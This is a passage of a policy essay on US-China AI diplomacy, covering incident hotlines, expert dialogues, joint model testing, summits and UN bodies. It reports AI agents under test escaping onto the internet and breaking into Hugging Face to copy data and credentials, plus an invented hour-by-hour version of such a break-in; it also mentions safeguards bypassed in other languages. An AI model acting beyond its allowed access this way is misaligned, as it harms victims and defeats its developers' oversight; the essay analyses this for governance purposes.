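Triolo's trigger would catch everything, and could overload the line with minor cases as agents become more common. The other two might miss the kind of event that made people want a channel. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. A duty officer who read that could reasonably have decided that it needed no urgent response. A better test for such cases might be whether anyone can say that the agents are under control, since nobody could say that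 on the first day.

The threshold for alerting leaders could also depend on which systems an incident affects. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Specialists could handle most other cases.

### A break-in hour by hour

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, told law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI realised only after the disclosure that its own agents had done it. The two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July.

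Now suppose the victim is Chinese and a working channel exists. The hours below are invented, but the agents work about as fast as OpenAI's did.

- Hour 0: Agents that an American company is testing break into a Chinese company that stores software for thousands of others. Neither government knows.
- Hour 8: The Chinese company's security staff notice an intruder working faster than any human team could. They alert the Cyberspace Administration.
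- Hour 13: The agents have done most of the damage they will do, including copying internal data and credentials.
- Hour 14: Some Chinese officials suspect an American intelligence agency. Beijing sends a message through the channel with the times of the intrusion and asks what Washington knows.
- Hour 15: An American duty officer uses a second line to confirm that the message is genuine, and promises an update within ten hours, even if there is no news.
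- Hour 16: CAISI passes the times to the leading American developers.
- Hour 22: One developer matches them to its own test and shuts the agents down.
- Hour 24: Washington tells Beijing that the intrusion came from a commercial test, lists the systems that the agents reached and names an engineer whom the Chinese company can call.
- Hour 30: The Chinese company finds that the list fits its own records, and replaces the stolen credentials.
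- Hour 62: The two armed forces could hold their first call on the Defense Telephone Link, if somebody requested it at hour 14.

In July, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did, so in a case like this the victim's government would start the conversation. Bessent described a channel in which a government reports incidents involving its own models, which doesn't cover this situation. Officials need to be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

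The scenario also assumes that the developer quickly realises it is responsible. OpenAI took more than five days from the start of the attack to do so. With a delay that long, Washington would honestly tell Beijing at hour 24 that it knew of no American involvement, and a few days later it would appear to have lied.

China might not believe a US explanation of an AI incident even if it were correct. On the day OpenAI acknowledged that its models had breached Hugging Face's systems, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Chinese ministry would be slower to accept this from Washington, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

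The list of affected systems is more convincing because a spy agency would be very reluctant to hand it over. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an attack and an accident equally likely, and that an innocent government would supply a full and accurate list within a day 80% of the time, and a guilty one 10% of the time. Receiving the list would cut Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 11%, while receiving nothing would raise it to 82%. An innocent government would therefore look guilty if the company involved was slow to report, which is a strong reason to make developers report quickly at home before relying on a line to a foreign government.

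### Hidden failures, false alarms and unanswered calls

Governments will sometimes hide failures, and companies will hide them from governments. Metz and Stone report that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. Washington would probably not have told Beijing about this, even if it had known. But a government can hide an incident only while the other side can't see it. Once AI agents are inside the other country's systems, staying quiet risks leading that country to conclude that it is under attack. A voluntary channel is therefore best suited to break-ins that cross the border. It will probably carry few reports of near misses inside a laboratory or of stolen models, at least until the theft becomes obvious.

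Honest false alarms do little harm if a message only asks for information, although too many would teach officials to ignore the line. Deliberately false reports are more worrying. A government could invent an incident to see how its rival reacts, but the rule that nobody has to act on a message limits the damage. It could also report a real attack as an accident to buy time, and the best defence against this is to check the details against the victim's own records.

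The objection with the most historical support is that calls would go unanswered. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a notification system does not require mutual trust, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). His argument is most plausible when China is the victim and wants answers. It is less plausible when a Chinese company's AI agents are out of control in American hospitals and Beijing would have to admit that a firm it supervises has failed. Beijing might also be unable to answer because it does not know who is running a Chinese open-weight model.

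Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start communicating regularly before they need to. Routine messages would at least show early whether anyone was reading them. A written channel would also avoid part of the problem of 2023, when Wei refused to take Austin's call. A written notice would have given his staff the American explanation without requiring him to be seen talking to Washington.

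## Unofficial expert talks and joint testing

An official who receives a warning through an incident channel has to know what the sender means by "agent" or "loss of control". Governments can learn this from experts who have worked out the meaning of such terms with their foreign counterparts in unofficial talks, where nobody negotiates, and in joint tests, where government institutes evaluate the same AI model and compare their methods.

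### How an unofficial dialogue works

A think tank, university or charity usually organises the talks and decides whom to invite. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for such organisers, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, the day before the Bletchley summit. It is written for meetings about catastrophic AI risks between people from American and Chinese institutions, most with a technical background and none representing a government.

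Most of the rules participants agree on beforehand help them speak freely. Under the Chatham House rule, they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers can keep the attendee list private, but secrecy makes a meeting less credible. Guest and colleagues suggest announcing only some of the names. Participants promise not to share technical specifics. They also need to understand how little influence each of them has at home. Otherwise, a researcher who calls for caution will look dishonest when her company releases a risky model a month later.

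Participants also need to prepare for differences in terminology. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) points out that the Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, which means protecting systems from attack. Two delegations can therefore agree that "safety" matters but mean different things by it. Guest and colleagues recommend a shared glossary and think compiling one could be a useful first joint project.

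By May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing group that studies and promotes AI safety, had found eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on frontier AI safety, while China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues on all subjects. Foreign policy and military experts dominated the meetings, and few scientists or company staff attended. The total has probably grown. A column in The Korea Times mentions a dozen discussions since 2023 but gives no source.

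Some of these unofficial dialogues have outlasted the official ones. The official channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after a change of president. R. David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks on AI and national security, drew on seven years of those talks in a 2026 conversation for Brookings' *From Geneva*.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known talks on frontier risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. The scientists who convened them include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. After each meeting the participants sign a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four statements.

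| Meeting | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, and at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | National authorities that can respond to AI emergencies, and joint research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence from developers that a system is safe before they deploy it, and red lines that others can check |

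The Beijing statement is the most specific. Its signatories wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows how hard such limits are to apply. Nobody had ordered the attack, but the statement covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and Hugging Face reported limited damage.

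Similar ideas appear in official texts, but it is hard to show that they came from IDAIS. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union named AI that deceives people or replicates itself without permission as a severe risk, in a statement from Seoul that China did not sign. Chinese officials had used some of this language before the Beijing meeting. Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024. In February, a Chinese standards body finalised a standard that mentioned deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, although *The State of AI Safety in China* found no concrete measures against these risks. The IDAIS scientists had proposed red lines in Oxford in October 2023, so they may have influenced Li, but other people were proposing them too.

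Ideas can also reach governments through people who hold several posts. Zhou Bowen runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the Chinese body that writes cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* calls this group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. In May 2026 he sat on the steering committee of an international scientific exchange that led to a joint report on research priorities, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). At the working group's first meeting that March, he called for work on frontier risks and for international recognition of test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

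Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the same steering committee, so agreement between the Singapore report and the IDAIS statements is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be. The organisers invite people who already take catastrophic risks seriously, as Guest and colleagues advise, so a unanimous statement is little evidence of what most Chinese or American scientists think.

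### Can people without authority change anything?

Participants in unofficial talks cannot commit a government, so critics reasonably ask what a signed statement is worth. Supporters usually point to the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

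The missile defence treaty also shows how slow that influence can be. In 1964, American scientists argued at a Pugwash meeting that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems at a summit in 1967. The treaty came in 1972, eight years after the Pugwash meeting, which would be a very long time in AI. Historians can't be sure how much of the Soviet change of mind to credit to the scientists.

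The objection is weaker when the audience is a company. Companies decide how to test their models, so their employees can adopt a good idea without waiting for a treaty or a diplomat's approval. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

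But willingness to listen does not guarantee action. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that companies worldwide had unevenly followed the safety commitments they made at the Seoul summit, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. DeepSeek had joined an earlier set of Chinese commitments but was missing from a second round.

Chinese participants often have closer ties to their government than Americans do, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. These ties help their ideas reach officials, but limit what they can say and make it harder to tell whether they are giving their own opinion. Funding adds to the difficulty, because ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety groups in China have "basically no money", partly because the law makes foreign funding difficult, so most of the work happens in universities and state-backed laboratories.

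### More Chinese research

Chinese experts now bring much more research of their own to these talks. Concordia AI's 2024 report counted an average of 6 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the seven months to late 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

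Concordia identified 28 key research groups in 2026, 20 of them at universities, compared with 11 groups in 2024. The 2024 report counted a group if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who are usually the senior ones, on at least three relevant papers. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one in ten of the papers counted in 2026.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of podcast host Nathan Labenz's visit, puts the increase in Chinese papers at more than tenfold, from "a couple" a month in 2023. Measured from Concordia's own earlier average, the increase is between nine- and tenfold. Labenz estimates American and other English-language output at between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, a range too wide to show how far behind China is.

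Paper counts measure research activity but are weak evidence of whether companies apply the research. Concordia's finding that five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results is a better guide to company practice, but the standard was low. A company met it by reporting a safety evaluation with any release in the past year, even if it released several other models without reporting one.

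### Leaks and the advice of 2023

Guest and colleagues hoped that unofficial talks would spread concern about AI safety and lead to deeper cooperation, but they also thought the talks could do harm. Participants might come away more excited about powerful AI than worried by it. Their own governments might accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting unauthorised diplomacy. Participants might also accidentally reveal how to build better AI, which could lead to dangerous systems sooner and spread the knowledge to more developers. Fear of such leaks could keep companies from sending anyone.

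They advised organisers to concentrate on concepts, choose people who would respect the rules, and avoid discussing military uses of AI, because national security encourages each side to think about winning. They thought that guests from third countries and a neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland would also help.

The warning about leaks is less compelling now than in 2023. American and Chinese models are perhaps only months apart, so a careless remark would reveal less. Chinese companies also publish many of their models as open weights, and Chinese researchers have more to teach. A leak could still matter if it revealed a new training method or a way to draw out a model's hacking ability, since a lead of a few months may depend on a few such ideas.

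Participants still face political risk. Maxwell notes that Concordia visited while the Trump administration was considering new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. Under such rules, an employee who met Chinese researchers could have more to explain, even if they discussed only safety.

Guest and colleagues suggested that participants in unofficial talks discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and tracking of the big computing clusters that train AI. Testing before release is now a subject for the official talks between Washington and Beijing, while licensing has little support in Washington. Unofficial talks are still useful because trade negotiators need advice on which tests are worth asking for.

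### How institutes test a model together

Joint testing starts with a model that every participating institute can use. The institutes agree on the tasks, the exact wording of the prompts, the number of attempts the model gets and how to score its answers. Each institute runs the tests on its own computers, and then they compare logs and look for the causes of any differences in their results. They have to share tasks, settings, code and results, but nobody has to hand over a secret model.

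Test settings can greatly affect the results. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. Both have measured correctly, but a minister who saw only the two numbers would think one institute had made a mistake.

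Two institutes can also get different scores for the same model by chance. If a model can do 60% of all tasks of a certain type, and each institute tests it on its own random sample of 50, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

The main group doing this work began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British government said the change reflected a new focus on the science of testing.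 The new name also suited Britain and the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

The network has published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Leaders | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages |
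| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| Agents, July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The members recorded each step to trace how differences in method affected the scores. They reported what they learned about how to test and did not judge the model itself.

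An AI model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Telugu or Kiswahili, a problem that no institute could easily study alone. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes joint tests using prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safety controls. The institutes found that protection varied by language and type of harm. Human and AI markers did not always agree on the answers, so a country that relies on automatic marking in a language its engineers cannot read could get a false sense of security.

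Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools, so an agent can reach a safe result through dangerous steps. The UK AI Security Institute names nine participants in the agent exercise, and the United States is not among them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) states that its AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests. The institutes again concentrated on method. They have since written a best-practice document and discussed it at a meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

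These exercises have made test results easier to compare, but they have not shown how dangerous the most capable systems are. The first two used open-weight models, which anyone could download, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. An institute needs a company's permission to test its closed models, and Britain's institute has obtained such permission.

### China outside the network

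China was not a founding member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as left out at first, and presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as an attempt to be included. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job was to represent China in international conversations about AI, including those with foreign safety institutes. The association did not appear to be set up to test models itself. ChinaTalk adds that it has no budget or staff of its own and is made up of people from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other bodies.

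This makes membership awkward for both sides. If the association joined, it would have to borrow testers from a body such as Shanghai AI Lab, which also develops models. The other members would then be showing a competitor their methods up close, which would matter little for language tests but a good deal for cybersecurity tests.

The network could invite China to some exercises and not others. The language test used Mandarin and Cantonese, and a Chinese institute could have checked translations and marked answers without learning anything sensitive. Zhou's idea of mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results, would require much more trust. Each side would have to believe that the other had tried hard to find problems, since a tester can produce a reassuring score by giving an agent too few attempts.

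### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also need a common account of what research has found. The countries at Bletchley asked for one, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

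Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the wording later. The AI report doesn't go through this process, so it is quicker to write but easier for governments to ignore. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter critical of Washington, reports that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition while China and Britain supported it. American researchers still contributed to that edition.

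Speed is still a problem. The 2026 edition appeared in February and covered evidence up to December 2025, so it could not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It also relies mostly on published research, so it can miss what companies know but do not publish about their unreleased models.

A shared report can settle what a study found, how strong the evidence is and what a term means, but not how much risk is acceptable. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. More evidence about AI accidents might not change governments' priorities, since a government without data centres or engineers has good reasons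 to want them whatever the risks.

Agreement on the evidence also does not settle who should pay for precautions. A developer state could accept every finding and still refuse a precaution that mostly protects other countries, unless those countries compensated it.

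## Summits, the United Nations and rival forums

Summits get prime ministers to talk about AI risk, which agreed evidence does not do, at least for a day or two. They have also been the main way for countries other than the United States and China to take part in AI diplomacy.

### What a summit can do

The host of a summit chooses the subject, and every government that attends has to find something to say about it, whereas in a bilateral meeting either side can keep a subject off the agenda. Companies can attend too. Leaders and companies make their promises in public, so breaking them is more embarrassing. A summit can also create bodies that continue working after it ends.

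At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, many delegates were meeting for the first time, and many of the ministers for digital policy were the first in their countries to hold such a post (Cuéllar, 2023, *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*). Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Cuéllar called the summit a "major diplomatic achievement". He was partly judging his colleagues' work, since he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had advised Britain on several of these ideas, but the institutes and the report have lasted.

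The weakness of the format is that each new host can change the subject.

| Summit | Main texts | Who signed or refused | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | The whole subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, a ministers' statement and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, without China; 16 companies made the commitments | Equal billing with innovation and inclusion |
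| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Minor |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | One of seven themes, with voluntary measures |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no commitment to test advanced models before release. A smaller group of governments, without China, backed a separate plan for governments and companies to work together on testing. Cuéllar seems to merge the two texts in describing the summit's main result as a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies to test advanced models before release, with China among the signatories.

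The two countries that had refused to sign in Paris signed the New Delhi Declaration, but it requires little of them. Companies at New Delhi promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve their tests in more languages. Both steps are useful, but neither would oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The Seoul commitments

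At Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set thresholds above which the company considered a model's risks intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

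That last promise is the strongest in the summit series because it could require a company to give up a product. However, each company sets its own thresholds and does its own measuring. If a company's threshold is "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a pathogen, its own staff decide whether the help they observe is substantial. If they decide that it is, they can add a filter and then judge whether the filter is good enough. The commitments provide no outside referee or penalty.

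By the time of the Paris summit, several of the largest American developers had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Others had not, including all the Chinese signatories. Brookings reported that experts at its July 2026 dialogue still complained that outsiders could see little of how frontier companies manage risks internally, beyond those frameworks and the summaries released with new models. The companies that published frameworks have therefore not shown that they are keeping their promise to stop.

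The Seoul commitments may have mattered more as a model for legislators. California's law SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The legislators also had advice from the state's own expert report, so the commitments were at most one influence. Companies covered by the law risk a fine, not just bad publicity, if they ignore it.

### The move away from safety in 2025

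JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Vance also criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said that restricting AI development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, according to Kraus. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

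The G7 moved in the same direction that June, changing the content of its statement on AI as well as the wording. The G7's main concerns were now the strain on power grids and the danger of being left out of the technological revolution. Two years earlier, it had agreed the Hiroshima process code of conduct, in which it asked developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or copy themselves.

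The obvious explanation is Donald Trump's return to office. Kraus writes that the new administration saw foreign technology rules as attacks on American companies and threatened tariffs in response. Some Republicans also saw "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, with some grounds, since the G7 code also covered misinformation, diversity and climate change. Allies who wanted calm relations with Washington had reason to avoid the subject.

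But Kraus also shows that France changed its mind earlier. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, a year before Trump's election, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for those models. In between, ChatGPT had set off an investment boom and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, a former minister close to President Macron, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. On this explanation, governments lost interest in safety when they saw a chance to build their own AI industries.

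Whittlestone offers other possible explanations, including competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. These explanations could all be true, and the French case suggests that Trump sped up a change that had already begun.

### Whether 2026 reversed it

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had opened an AI dialogue, and the Security Council had invited company leaders to describe the dangers of AI. Governments had become more interested even though Trump was still president, the rivalry with China was no weaker and AI companies had far more money, so those conditions alone cannot explain the earlier lack of interest. The new factors were Anthropic's Mythos model and the escape of OpenAI's agents. Whittlestone had suggested that a striking new capability or a public failure might revive political interest, and had urged advocates to have proposals ready.

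The texts that large groups of governments sign changed much less. When France hosted the G7 in Évian in June 2026, it invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Brookings reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and that incident sharing came up in their discussions. But none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, although ministers had updated its reporting scheme weeks before. Later that month the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington that favoured growth.

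Both meetings took place before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide to its effect. The Geneva summit and Britain's G20 year, both in 2027, will be better tests. For now, leaders are discussing safety again, including in talks between the two AI superpowers, but it is no longer central to agreements among large groups of countries.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies in a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The scientific panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains. The panel can therefore present evidence to governments but not recommend policies.

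The UN's scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The UN secretary-general chose them and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the American objection as strong. Even so, two Americans joined the panel, as did two Chinese experts. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

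Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members took office. The panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already don't. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

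The report covers much more than frontier risks, from crop science to children's rights. Its breadth is part of its appeal to governments that found the Bletchley agenda too narrow, but it leaves less space for any one danger. According to Brookings, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

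### The UN's Global Dialogue

Companies, scientists and campaigners joined governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegations included more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

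The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI; the divide between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging agreement listed by the meeting's chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations broadly agreed that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks, that gaps in computing power and skills need investment, that governments must protect human rights and especially children, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The list does not include preventing misuse or loss of control as a separate subject.

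Civil society groups had asked the chairs to include red lines, such as bans on AI that kills people and on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas of agreement contain no such bans.

The General Assembly had asked the meeting for discussion, not rules, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not producing rules. Several of the experts at the Brookings event thought the meeting was the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. They also pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments renew the Dialogue's mandate, it will not be there to discuss the panel's later reports.

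### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair". António Guterres attended the ceremony and later promised the UN's support, according to a Chinese account reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*.

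A council of WAICO's members will take decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, lists three priorities for the organization: building up members' AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the priorities is about testing models or restraining developers.

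SESEC counted 37 members soon after the signing. Sixteen were in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The list included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any Western country. According to a Chinese estimate, the members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for a large part of both. Experts at the Brookings event said that WAICO had few African participants, but African states make up more than a third of SESEC's list.

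WAICO is still being set up. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China's foreign ministry says China was the first member to do so. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and a ministry spokesman told Xinhua and other media that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries. Russia's government has accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November.

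China offered more immediate benefits at the same Shanghai conference. Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The state planning commission published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including security. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators presented the partnerships with 28 other countries as a reason for Washington's sudden interest in AI talks, an explanation that flatters China and is hard to test. The more sceptical view at the Brookings event was that WAICO is largely for show, and that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

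### Why access comes first for many states

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Many governments want the seat so they can ask for computers, training and money. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, asked the Global Dialogue for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress".

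The UN panel's figures help to explain this. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in poorer countries lags far behind, and about 2.2 billion people are not online at all. A health minister in a poorer country can name patients who would benefit from an AI tool in their language, but no one whom an escaped AI agent has hurt.

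A government without AI developers also contributes little by promising restraint. A pledge by Zambia not to train a dangerous frontier model would change nothing, while a pledge by other countries to supply data centres would change a good deal. Access also brings influence, because a country whose engineers understand frontier models can judge what foreign companies and governments tell it about them.

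The main weakness of the access-first view is that poorer countries may be badly placed to cope when AI goes wrong. Criminals with capable models can attack a hospital in Lusaka as easily as one in London, and the one in Lusaka probably has fewer people to defend it. The UN panel found that many existing harms from AI fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged groups.

Some kinds of help would serve both goals. Because a model's safeguards can vary from one language to another, a country that trained people to test models in its own languages would gain both expertise and protection, which cheap access to a foreign model would not provide on its own. Donors who care about safety could therefore pay for testing laboratories as well as data centres, which would probably meet less resistance than asking poorer countries to sign declarations.

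### Broad membership or strong commitments

How many members an agreement needs depends on the danger. An agreement to limit what frontier developers do needs only a few signatories, if they are the right ones. By the panel's figures, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover about 10%. Dealing with misuse requires wider membership, because a criminal can run an open-weight model from almost any country, and police there have to be willing to act. The UN's breadth is therefore more useful against misuse than for restraining developers.

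Broad forums also tend to produce weaker texts, as the summit series shows. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration, which put safety first in its title. The later New Delhi text had more than 80 signatories and relied on voluntary measures. The text was weaker partly because the politics had changed, but a text that the United States, China and dozens of developing countries can all accept is unlikely to contain much that any of them would find burdensome.

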